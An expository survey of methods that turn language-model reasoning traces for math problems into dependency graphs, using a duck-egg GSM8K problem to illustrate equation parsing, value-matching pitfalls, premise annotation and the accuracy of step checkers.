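# Representing language model reasoning traces as graphs to locate errors in mathematical solutions

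## Written solutions, steps and dependency graphs

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate work that a language model writes before or with its answer. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. For a mathematical problem, the trace usually resembles a student's worked solution, with a few equations, sentences between them and a result at the end. When the result is wrong, the mistake may be visible in the trace. Researchers look for it by turning the trace into a dependency graph, in which each step is a point and an arrow runs from each step to every later step that uses it.

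A problem about duck eggs appears often in this literature. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes 4 into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. How much money does she make a day? The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions in ordinary language. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the problem's reference solution (the known correct solution supplied with it) as two equations, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18.

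### Short solutions and long traces

Ordinary language models write short solutions. The 3,400 solutions from twelve open models in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averaged about 5 steps on grade-school problems and at most 9 on olympiad problems.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long traces that include checking, backtracking and alternative attempts. It typically writes its thinking between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its answer (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*). In *AutoL2S* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an average of 260 tokens per GSM8K problem before fine-tuning on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 1,321 after. On olympiad problems, the average rose from 896 tokens to 11,322, and accuracy rose from 38% to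 44%.

Much of the extra text in reasoning traces differs in kind from the steps of a written solution. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cut traces into pieces of a sentence or less and labelled what each piece does. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 455.6 pieces per problem. Some pieces are calculations, while others are plans or expressions of doubt, and a doubt cannot be incorrect in the way an equation can. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about 6 times. They also give up on some lines of work (abandoned branches), so a long trace can contain many mistakes that the model has already corrected or abandoned later in the trace.

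### What a right answer leaves open

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps are sound, partly because of how developers train reasoning models. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the reward in prominent published recipes depends mainly on whether the answer is right. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it depended only on the answer and the format of the output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace "valid" only if each step obeys the rules of the subject and the steps fit together and support the conclusion. Training on answers alone does not require this. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four combinations of right or wrong reasoning with a right or wrong answer. The troublesome one is bad reasoning with a good answer, because a grader who looks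 only at answers always passes it.

A solution can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators sort such solutions from a small Qwen model into six kinds. A solution may find x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks only for |x|. It may cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, test a rule on three cases and declare it general, divide by x without checking that x is not zero, or assume that a triangle is equilateral when the equilateral case happens to give the right answer. The sixth kind is the miracle step, where the right value appears after confused working, with no derivation. When the model had to answer without working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time on miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other kinds. Mang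 and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the answers. Guessing is a weak explanation for right answers on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but a better one on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. For the two olympiad-level sources, the figures were 32.2% and 51.8%. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to very hard physics questions from three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 traces with correct answers, though this count is somewhat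 uncertain because the lead author had to settle most of the 24 labels.

Puduppully and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by using iGSM, an artificial counterpart of GSM8K whose generator records exactly which quantities each quantity depends on. They trained small models on valid traces only. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces had correct form and arithmetic but wrong dependencies. For example, in one iGSM problem the number of salivary glands per manatee and the number of manatees per salt marsh both equal 21. A trace that adds the second instead of the first still gets the right total, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

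Answer-only training can still produce mostly valid steps. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports an audit of 1,768 correct traces from a model rewarded only for its answers on logic problems, in which 94.6% of the asserted steps followed logically. But at about 50 steps per trace, that leaves an average of nearly three unsupported steps in each.

### The egg problem as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each linking two nodes. In a directed graph, the edges are arrows. The graph of the correct egg solution has six nodes. Four hold facts from the problem (16 eggs laid, 3 eaten, 4 baked and $2 per egg), and two hold steps (9 eggs left and $18 earned). Arrows run from the 16, the 3 and the 4 to the 9, and from the 9 and the $2 to the $18.

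*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) draws an edge, or arrow, from step i to step j when step j requires the result of step i. Being close together on the page is not enough. A step's premises are the nodes with arrows directly into it, so the 9 has three premises and the 18 has two. A path is a series of arrows followed in their direction, such as 3 → 9 → 18. A node's ancestors are all the nodes with a path to it, and its descendants are all the nodes it has a path to. In the egg graph, every other node is an ancestor of the 18. The 3 has two descendants, the 9 and the 18, while the price has only the 18.

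The graph is also acyclic, meaning that no path leads back to where it began. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) derives this from the fact that a language model can base each step only on the problem and earlier text, whereas a cycle would make some step depend on a later one. The steps are therefore written in an order that the arrows permit, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls a topological ordering. The arrows usually permit other orders too. For example, Janet's price can come first or just before the multiplication, as long as the 9 comes before the 18.

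Correct solutions to the same problem can also have different graphs. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reproduces an answer by the model Gemma-2-9B that goes 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18. This answer is just as correct, but its graph has an extra node for the 7, and the 16 enters one step later.

### What a numbered list leaves out

The same problem appears in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) with a solution in seven steps, which come to this:

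1. The ducks lay 16 eggs.
2. After breakfast, 13 remain.
3. After baking, 9 remain.
4. Janet has 9 eggs to sell.
5. The price is $2 an egg.
6. The sales bring in $18.
7. Check: 9 × 2 = 18.

Although the solution is written as a list, a step doesn't always depend on the one before it. Step 5 comes straight from the problem and would stand even if steps 1 to 4 were all wrong. Step 6 uses the price from step 5 and the 9 calculated in step 3, which step 4 only repeats. No other step uses step 7. A sampled solution in *Quiet-STaR* (2024) has a stranger unused line, 3 + 4 + 16 = 23, before the usual steps to 9 and 18. The equation is true, but removing it would not change the answer.

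In a seven-line solution, a reader can easily tell which earlier lines a step depends on. In a trace several hundred steps long, the relevant line may be pages back. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix this problem. It is fixable because a step generally depends on very few others. In the graphs that Lee and colleagues built, nodes averaged between 1.3 and 2 incoming arrows, whatever the length of the trace.

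The graph helps answer three questions: which step is wrong, which later steps inherit the error, and which steps the answer does not need. For example, Phan and colleagues planted the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 in a reasoning model's work on the egg problem. The planted step is itself wrong, while the later results, 10 eggs left and a total of $20, inherit the error through correct arithmetic. Following the arrows forward from the 6 finds both results. To answer the third question, a reader can follow the arrows backward from the answer. The answer does not need any step this misses, such as the 23 above.

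Some of the steps that the forward search flags may be correct. The solution with x = −5, for example, goes on to a correct |x| = 5. In Phan and colleagues' example, the thinking concluded with the wrong amount, $20, but the model then gave the right final answer, $18. In unaltered traces, this happened in at most 1.9% of cases for any model they tested. Even so, the written steps can differ from the computation behind the answer, which is the problem of faithfulness.

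### Who checks the steps, and how to score the checker

The arrows show what to check a step against, but the checking itself needs a separate tool. A computer algebra system can check plain equations. For wordier steps, researchers mostly use a process reward model or a model judge. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, either on human labels or on estimates of how often a given step leads to the right answer. A model judge is a general language model prompted to label or grade another model's steps. Zheng and colleagues found that the process reward models of 2024 performed poorly on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, where they did worse than general models with a suitable prompt.

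Both tools tend to accept flawed solutions when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged correct solutions while keeping the answer valid, by removing a fact from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting a step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models, each able to solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, then graded the results. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4% of the damaged solutions, while GPT-5 marked down only 51.6%. The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the solution matched theirs. Process reward models failed in similar ways. Deleted steps were the hardest to notice, for people as well as models, though it is debatable whether a gap that any reader could fill is a flaw. Shuffled steps are more clearly a flaw, and a graph should help detect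 them because some step then uses a result that the text has not yet reached.

Four measures describe how good a checker is. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are wrong. Recall is the share of the wrong items that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the checker rates a random wrong item as more suspicious than a random right one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1.

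*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) reports results for an automatic checker of whole traces. The traces came from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that got 952 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions wrong. The checker flagged 540 traces with a precision of 87.6%, so about 473 of the flagged traces had wrong answers. This gives a recall of roughly 50% and an F1 of 0.63. The AUROC was 0.741. The precision is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging traces at random would have scored 72%.

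For arrows, precision is the share of proposed arrows that belong in the graph, and recall is the share of true arrows that the method finds. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify, while a superfluous one only adds some reading. ProcessBench defines F1 differently, as the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so its scores are not comparable with ordinary F1 scores.

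## Building a graph from the equations in a solution

The way to find the arrows with the least computation is to use a short program instead of a language model. The program picks out the equations in a solution, checks the arithmetic, and compares values to work out where each number came from. This works on tidy arithmetic like the egg problem, but it can fail on ordinary mathematical writing.

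### Finding and checking the equations

The usual tool for extracting equations is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. A simple one matches a number, an arithmetic sign, another number, an equals sign and a result. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) applies a pattern of this form to solutions from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. A computer algebra system, usually the Python library SymPy, then calculates the left side and compares it with the stated result.

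The output is an equation chain, the ordered list of arithmetic claims in a trace. Hegde writes the chain as (e₁, …, eₘ). Each claim eⱼ has the form ℓⱼ = cⱼ, where ℓⱼ is an expression and cⱼ is its stated result.

Small parsing bugs can cause errors that go unnoticed. An early version of Hegde's parser read the minus in "60-20" as a negative sign, so it found two numbers and no equation. As a result, the parser dropped 14 lines, all subtractions, from 13 traces.

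An equation checker also needs a rule for rounding, because a strict comparison marks 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 as false. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, accepts any result that is correctly rounded to the number of digits shown. Its checker passes 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.9526 but flags 0.95300, because the value to five decimals is 0.95263. It raised no false alarms on the 6,875 calculations it read in the benchmark's reference solutions. Zhang instead lets up to a fifth of a solution's equations fail, to allow for parsing mistakes. This is lenient because the solutions averaged about three to five readable equations, and a solution with five can pass with one false equation.

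### Turning the chain into a program

The next job is to find out where each number on a left side came from. Hegde's abstraction rule, α, replaces each number x in ℓⱼ as follows:

- α(x) = qᵢ, if x equals the question quantity qᵢ
- α(x) = rₖ, if x equals cₖ, the result of an earlier step k < j
- α(x) = x, otherwise

Each step then defines a variable, rⱼ = α(ℓⱼ). Together these definitions form a straight-line program, which runs from top to bottom without loops or branches. Its output is the variable that holds the trace's final answer. The graph has an arrow to each variable from everything in its definition.

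LLaMA-2-7B-chat's wrong solution to the egg problem goes 16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82. Hegde's parser labels the quantities in the question q₀ = 2 (the price), q₁ = 3 (eggs eaten), q₂ = 4 (eggs baked) and q₃ = 16 (eggs laid). The rule gives this program, with steps numbered from zero and ŷ standing for the answer:

| Equation in the trace | Line of the program | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
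| 16 × 3 = 48 | r₀ = q₃ × q₁ | q₃ → r₀, q₁ → r₀ |
| 48 − 3 = 45 | r₁ = r₀ − q₁ | r₀ → r₁, q₁ → r₁ |
| 45 − 4 = 41 | r₂ = r₁ − q₂ | r₁ → r₂, q₂ → r₂ |
| 2 × 41 = 82 | ŷ = q₀ × r₂ | q₀ → ŷ, r₂ → ŷ |

The graph has eight nodes and eight arrows, and SymPy confirms all four equations. The mistake is in the first line, which multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. Checking the arithmetic cannot reveal a wrong plan like this, where the choice of operations does not fit the problem. But the program makes the plan explicit, and anyone can rerun the program with different numbers, as Hegde does to test traces. Hegde treats the program as a hypothesis about the procedure that the trace describes and does not claim that the model computed its answer this way.

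Longer expressions can be drawn as a graph in more than one way. Under Hegde's rule, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 becomes one node with three incoming arrows. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Graph Enhanced Exemplars Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, break each expression into operations on two numbers, so their graph would have an extra node for 16 − 3, even though the solution never mentions 13. Two graphs are only worth comparing if they follow the same convention.

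### When two quantities have the same value

Matching by value becomes ambiguous as soon as two quantities are equal. Suppose Janet charged $9 an egg instead of $2. A correct solution would be 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 9 = 81. One of the nines in the second step is the number of eggs left and the other is the price. But the rule tries question quantities first, so it takes both for the price:

- r₀ = q₃ − q₁ − q₂
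- ŷ = q₀ × q₀

The number of eggs left now has no outgoing arrow. A backward search from the answer would therefore make the first step look unnecessary, and a forward search from a mistake in that step would find no later steps that depend on it. Trying earlier results first does not help, because both nines would then match r₀ and the graph would omit the price.

The program still returns 81, so the wrong match doesn't affect the answer until one of the numbers changes. If each egg cost $10, the program would return 10 × 10 = 100 instead of the correct 90.

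A published example has the same fault. *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chung and Toshniwal, Amazon, 2026) converts GSM8K solutions into equations with variables. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. The solution is 100/2 = 50, 15 × 2 = 30 and 100 − 50 − 30 − 15 = 5. The converted version uses the same variable for the 2 in "half" and the 2 in "twice". If Betty started with a quarter of the money, that variable would become 4, and her grandparents' gift would grow from $30 to $60. The equations would then give $0 as the amount she still needs, when the correct answer is $30.

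Chung and Toshniwal knew about this problem and say they use a language model to give separate variables to quantities that merely happen to be equal. However, in the prompt they print, they tell the model to give a repeated number the same variable. Their last check, which runs the equations and compares the result with the known answer, cannot detect when two equal quantities have been confused, because swapping equal values never changes the result.

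Naming each quantity would solve this problem. In the artificial dataset iGSM, each line of a trace names a quantity before giving its value, so Puduppully and colleagues can check which names a step uses and ignore the values. Matching by value would hardly work there, because all arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23 and only 23 values exist. Ordinary solutions rarely name their quantities so consistently.

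### Numbers and steps that the rules miss

Some numbers in a correct solution come from neither the question nor an earlier step. Chung and Toshniwal give the example of Weng, who earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The solution starts with 12/60 = 0.2, but the 60, the number of minutes in an hour, isn't in the question. The abstraction rule leaves the 60 as a bare number. That is reasonable here, but the rule would do the same with a number the model had made up.

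A bare number can also be the result of a calculation that isn't shown. The extraction prompt in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) contains a version of the egg solution that goes straight to 16 − 7 = 9. The 7 is the sum of 3 and 4, but that sum isn't written out, so the 7 matches no earlier result and the graph doesn't connect the 3 and the 4 to the answer.

Rounding complicates matching as well as checking. If one step states 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 and a later step uses 3.3, an exact comparison finds no link. A looser comparison would link the two values, but would also link more unrelated quantities.

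Many steps are not written as equations. "Janet has 16 eggs and eats 3. That leaves 13." is a clear subtraction, but it is split across two sentences and has no minus or equals sign. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) quote a harder case in *Calc-X and Calcformers*: "ten pages per day means seventy pages per week". The numbers are written as words, the multiplication is implicit, and the 7 days in a week are not mentioned.

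A language model can rewrite such sentences as equations. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* prompts the model to turn verbal quantities into numbers, replace phrases like "the remainder" with their values, and keep only the steps that lead to the final answer. The last instruction is bad for error analysis because it removes the unused work that a graph should show.

Algebra raises a more basic difficulty. In a sample solution from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, Jeff and Brad split $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The model writes x + 4x = 100, then 5x = 100, then x = 100/5 = 20, and answers 80. Only 100/5 = 20 is an arithmetic claim. The equation 5x = 100 on its own is a condition on x, so SymPy cannot mark it true or false. SymPy could confirm that it follows from x + 4x = 100, but only if the parser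 had already linked the two lines, and that link is the arrow the parser is supposed to produce. The rule also finds no source for the 5, and no equation produces the 80, so the program has no output.

Finally, a model may correct an equation partway through a trace. Hegde gives the example "12 × 4 = 46 … no, 48". The parser counts the 46 as a false equation, even though the model corrected it immediately. The 48 has no equation, so a later step that uses it would not match any earlier equation. Hegde did not measure how often such corrections occur. They probably matter little for LLaMA-2's short solutions and much more for the long traces of reasoning models.

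### KisMATH: matching expressions instead of values

In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to competition mathematics by matching whole expressions. They used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2024. The nodes of their graphs are the numbers and formulas in the question, the solution and the answer.

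SymPy parses each expression into a tree. The tree for 4 + 5, for example, has a plus sign at the top and the 4 and the 5 below it. Two expressions match if they are identical strings or if their trees share a node, so 4 matches 4 + 5. The algorithm then builds the graph backward:

1. Start at the answer and find every earlier expression that matches it.
2. Repeat the search from each match, looking only at the text before it, until the search reaches the question.
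3. Delete any node that has no connection to an expression in the question.
4. Reverse the arrows so that they run from the question to the answer.

The dataset has 1,671 problems:

| Source | Problems | Average nodes | Average arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 983 | 14.2 | 40.8 |
| MATH500 | 384 | 28.7 | 260.8 |
| AIME | 304 | 50.6 | 566.6 |

These graphs are very dense. The AIME graphs have about 11 arrows per node, while Lee and colleagues' graphs average at most 2. The comparison is rough because their nodes are pieces of text rather than expressions. Still, a typical expression in an AIME solution is unlikely to depend on 11 others.

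The matching rule explains much of the excess. One problem in the dataset asks how many dumplings Larry cooked for 8 males and 6 females if each female ate 3 and each male ate one more than that. The solution calculates 6 × 3 = 18 for the females and 3 + 1 = 4 for each male. The rule links these expressions because both contain a 3, although neither uses the other's result. In algebra, it can likewise link any two formulas that contain x. Saha and colleagues call their graphs causal, but the rule detects shared expressions, which are weaker evidence of dependence. They support the causal claim with interventions on models.

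The solutions were also selected and formatted to suit the method. Saha and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers, and they removed geometry problems because algebraic parsing cannot recover the relation in a sentence like "let O be the midpoint of AB". They told o3 to write every formula in LaTeX (a standard notation for typesetting mathematics), on a single line, with no words inside it. Still, about 10% of the graphs contained only the answer until someone repaired them by hand, for example by changing "4+5 is 9" to "4+5=9". The repairs affected only 88 of about 40,000 nodes and 71 of about 300,000 arrows, so a single unreadable line can evidently disconnect a whole solution.

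Another drawback of the backward search for locating errors is that it never reaches a line that shares nothing with the later work, so the graph omits that line.

### How much of a solution the rules can read

GSM8K's own solutions are among the easiest worded solutions to parse, because they repeat most calculations between double angle brackets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* explains that fixed rules and a fine-tuned language model added these annotations for use with a calculator. The annotations are very rarely wrong, but they are often missing from lines that could have had one.

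With this help, regular expressions alone worked for 6,282 of the 7,473 training examples (84%) and 1,065 of the 1,319 test examples (80.7%) in Chung and Toshniwal's study. Adding a language model to extract unmarked equations, sort out variables and repair failed chains raised coverage to 97.8% and 97.3%. All these figures are for the dataset's own solutions, and free model output lacks their annotations.

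Kadlčík and colleagues show how much the annotations matter. They converted GSM8K's annotated formulas one for one, but on AQuA-RAT, a set of 100,000 problems with free-text explanations, the same tools recovered an average of only 1.6 calculations per explanation. That average somewhat understates what the parser found, because they discarded any equation that SymPy did not confirm. The parser did well on explanations that used equals signs consistently and usually found nothing in the rest.

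There is less evidence for model output. Zhang's parser covered 78.3% of the correct-answer solutions that Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote for GSM8K before further training. This is weaker than Chung and Toshniwal's 84%, because a solution counts as covered if the parser can read even one equation in it. The remaining fifth or so passed the arithmetic check by default because the parser could read none of their equations. Broader patterns, which also recognised dollar amounts, percentages and equality stated in words, found about 15% more expressions.

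Formulas in LaTeX are easier to find because markers show where each one begins and ends. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), regular expressions found 87 of 95 formulas in five model responses. All eight misses came from two responses, so a few graphs can be badly damaged even when the average error rate is low.

None of these figures measures whether the arrows are correct. *Mathematical Derivation Graphs* (2024) measured this for equations in published research papers, where identifying which equation the authors derived from which is harder than linking the steps of a school exercise. The best fixed rules reached an F1 of about 48%, and the language models of the time did no better.

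## Using a language model to find which steps depend on which

Language models can interpret many sentences that a parser can't. From "Janet has 16 eggs and eats 3. That leaves 13.", a model can work out that the 13 comes from the 16 and the 3. When a number appears twice with different meanings, as in 9 eggs at $9 each, the wording usually shows which one is the price. But the arrows a model draws between steps are judgements that calculation can't confirm, so researchers have to compare them with labels from people or other models.

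### Cutting, labelling and linking

A language model usually extracts the graph in three stages: it cuts the trace into steps, labels what each step does, and identifies each step's premises. ReasoningFlow, which Lee and colleagues designed for long traces, uses all three. Mukherjee and colleagues skip the labelling, which matters less for the short solutions they study. They call a solution with each step's premises marked a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain, or PARC.

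When Lee and colleagues asked a model to split a whole trace into pieces, some pieces did not match the original text and others ran to more than 10,000 characters. They therefore split each trace into paragraphs by rule, then had a model split the paragraphs. The model divides a sentence that serves two purposes, such as "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", which states a result and a plan to check it. The model tended to make smaller pieces than people did. Lee and colleagues found that this rarely changed the graph's overall structure, though they judged this from examples, not measurements.

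In the second stage, the model labels all the pieces of a trace in one request. It then uses a separate request to pick out the pieces that state an answer, because it sometimes missed all of them the first time.

Papers differ in how they carry out the third stage. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a single prompt to get the dependencies of every sentence. ReasoningFlow makes one request per piece and specifies which kinds of arrow that type of piece can receive. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small Llama model to check every pair of steps separately for a dependency.

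### What counts as a premise

PARC defines a premise set by two conditions. Let F(s | P) be 1 if the steps in P are enough to tell whether step s is correct, and 0 if they are not. Then P is a premise set for s if:

- **Verifiability:** F(s | P) = 1
- **Minimality:** F(s | P without p) = 0, for every step p in P

In step 6 of the seven-step egg solution, the sales bring in $18. A reader can check this from step 3 (9 eggs remain) and step 5 (the price is $2), but not from either one alone. If step 2 (13 eggs remain) were added, the set would no longer be minimal, because the reader can check the $18 without it.

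PARC treats the question as step 0 and allows it as a premise. Read literally, the definition would then let the question be the only premise of every step, since a capable reader could check the $18 by solving the whole problem again. PARC's prompt avoids this by asking which steps the next step directly relies on. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses nearly the same prompt with GPT-5. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* has a similar definition but requires a step to be "locally" derivable from its premises.

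A step can also have more than one premise set. Step 4 of the egg solution repeats the 9 from step 3, so steps 4 and 5 would work just as well for checking step 6. ReasoningFlow requires the arrow to come from the original statement rather than the repetition. Without such a rule, a model can lose marks for choosing an equally valid premise set.

PARC's definition also covers wrong steps, which is essential for locating errors. The premises of the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 are the 3 and the 4, because a reader needs both to see that the sum is false. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* instead uses the earlier steps that suffice to derive a step. Taken literally, this means a false sum has no premises, because nothing suffices to derive it.

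### One request per step or one per pair

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two procedures. In the aggregative procedure, the model receives the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises. In the dyadic procedure, the model takes one pair of steps at a time and judges whether the later one relies on the earlier one.

The test set had 607 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. About a third were correct, a third had wrong answers, and a third were correct solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted an error, adjusting the later steps to match. The reference premises came from o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. These are some of the results for the aggregative procedure, in per cent:

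| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 | 63.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 |

The larger models found most of the reference premises but also added others. On MATH, about three in ten of the arrows they proposed were not in the reference.

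The dyadic procedure was less accurate overall. These are GPT-4o's results on GSM8K:

| Solutions | Aggregative precision | Aggregative recall | Dyadic precision | Dyadic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.4 | 93.7 | 75.3 | 99.0 |
| Wrong answer | 85.0 | 95.0 | 67.7 | 92.7 |
| Inserted error | 83.4 | 94.7 | 67.3 | 79.4 |

Precision fell because the model often accepted indirect premises. In the egg solution, for example, it might link the 13 eggs in step 2 to the $18 in step 6, although the $18 depends on the 13 eggs only through the 9 eggs. Whether a set of premises is minimal depends on the whole set, so judging pairs one by one cannot ensure it. Recall improved only on correct solutions and dropped sharply on those with an inserted error, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding errors.

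Judging pairs also takes many more requests than making one request per step. A solution with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 21 for the seven-step egg solution and about 104,000 for an average QwQ-32B trace on AIME, which has 456 steps.

Even one request per step is expensive for long traces, because each request has to include earlier text again. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 to annotate 1,260 traces, or roughly $2 each. Their requests used about 1.2 billion input tokens and only 17.5 million output tokens.

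### Why a missing arrow does more harm than an extra one

If the graph of the egg solution lacks the arrow from step 3 to step 6, a checker given only the premises the graph lists for step 6 has the price but not the number of eggs, so it may reject a correct $18 or accept a wrong answer. The missing arrow also disrupts forward and backward searches, as it did when value matching failed to distinguish the 9 eggs from the $9 price.

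A model that rarely misses an arrow can still miss part of a long path. The longest path in PARC's graphs averaged about six steps. If a model has a 95% chance of finding each arrow, and its misses are independent, it has a 74% chance of finding every arrow in a path of six. For a path of 20 arrows, the chance falls to 36%. A missed arrow matters less when another path connects the same two steps.

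An extra arrow adds some reading and can also mislead, because an arrow from a wrong step to a sound one makes the sound step appear to inherit the error. A person can find this mistake by reading the two steps that the arrow connects. A missing arrow is harder to find because nothing shows which steps to compare, so the person may have to search the whole earlier trace.

### ReasoningFlow's labels

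PARC has one kind of node and one kind of arrow. This suits short solutions, but the plans, doubts and repetitions in long traces relate to earlier text in other ways. ReasoningFlow has eight types for the pieces that the model writes, plus a ninth label, Context, for text from the user:

| Node type | What the piece does |
|---|---|
| Planning | States what to do next |
| Fact | Recalls outside knowledge, such as a formula |
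| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier pieces |
| Restatement | Repeats earlier content without adding to it |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may not be true |
| Example | Gives a concrete case of a general idea |
| Reflection | Expresses an opinion or feeling about earlier pieces |
| Conclusion | States an intermediate or final answer to the question |

There are fourteen types of arrow:

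| Edge type | What it connects |
|---|---|
| infer | A premise to its result |
| execute | A plan to the step that carries it out |
| restate | A statement to its repetition |
| elaborate-fact | A general fact to a more specific one |
| exemplify | A concept to an example of it |
| proceed | A piece to the plan it motivates |
| verify | A piece to a plan to check it |
| decompose | A broad plan to a narrower one |
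| backtrack | A plan to an alternative plan |
| positive | A piece to a reflection that approves of it |
| negative | A piece to a reflection that rejects or doubts it |
| uncertain | A piece to a reflection that expresses uncertainty or confusion |
| support | A piece to an independently derived piece that agrees with it |
| attack | A piece to one that contradicts or corrects it |

Here is how the labels might apply to an invented attempt at the egg problem, with Q standing for the question:

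| No. | Text | Node type | Incoming arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First, let me find what all the eggs would sell for. | Planning | proceed from Q |
| 2 | 16 × 2 = 34. | Reasoning | execute from 1, infer from Q |
| 3 | I'm not sure about that. | Reflection | uncertain from 2 |
| 4 | Let me redo it. | Planning | verify from 2, proceed from 3 |
| 5 | 16 × 2 = 32. | Reasoning | execute from 4, infer from Q, attack from 2 |
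| 6 | But she doesn't sell all the eggs. | Reasoning | infer from Q |
| 7 | Let me count the eggs she has left instead. | Planning | proceed from 6, backtrack from 1 |
| 8 | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. | Reasoning | execute from 7, infer from Q |
| 9 | So she makes 9 × 2 = $18. | Conclusion | infer from 8, infer from Q |

The labels show whether a later piece uses an earlier result or only responds to it. Three arrows lead from the false 34 in piece 2 to a doubt, a plan to check and a correction. None is an "infer" arrow, so no later result depends on the 34. A backward search from the $18 along "infer" arrows reaches only piece 8 and the question. If the search followed every arrow, it would also reach piece 1, the abandoned plan.

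Some labels are debatable. Piece 6 follows so directly from the question that another annotator might call it a Restatement, and its incoming arrow would then be "restate" instead of "infer". Lee and colleagues found that disagreements about arrows often began with a disagreement about a node's type. Annotators most often disagreed about whether a piece counted as Reasoning or as something else.

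### How accurate the arrows are

Models identify dependencies very accurately when the steps are few and clearly separated. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* tested them on questions that require combining two to four facts, using a dataset that supplies the correct graphs. Given the steps, GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.986 on the dependencies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.994. When the models also had to produce the steps, GPT-5 recovered 81% of the true dependencies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89%. The questions were not mathematical, and the graphs were much smaller than those of long traces.

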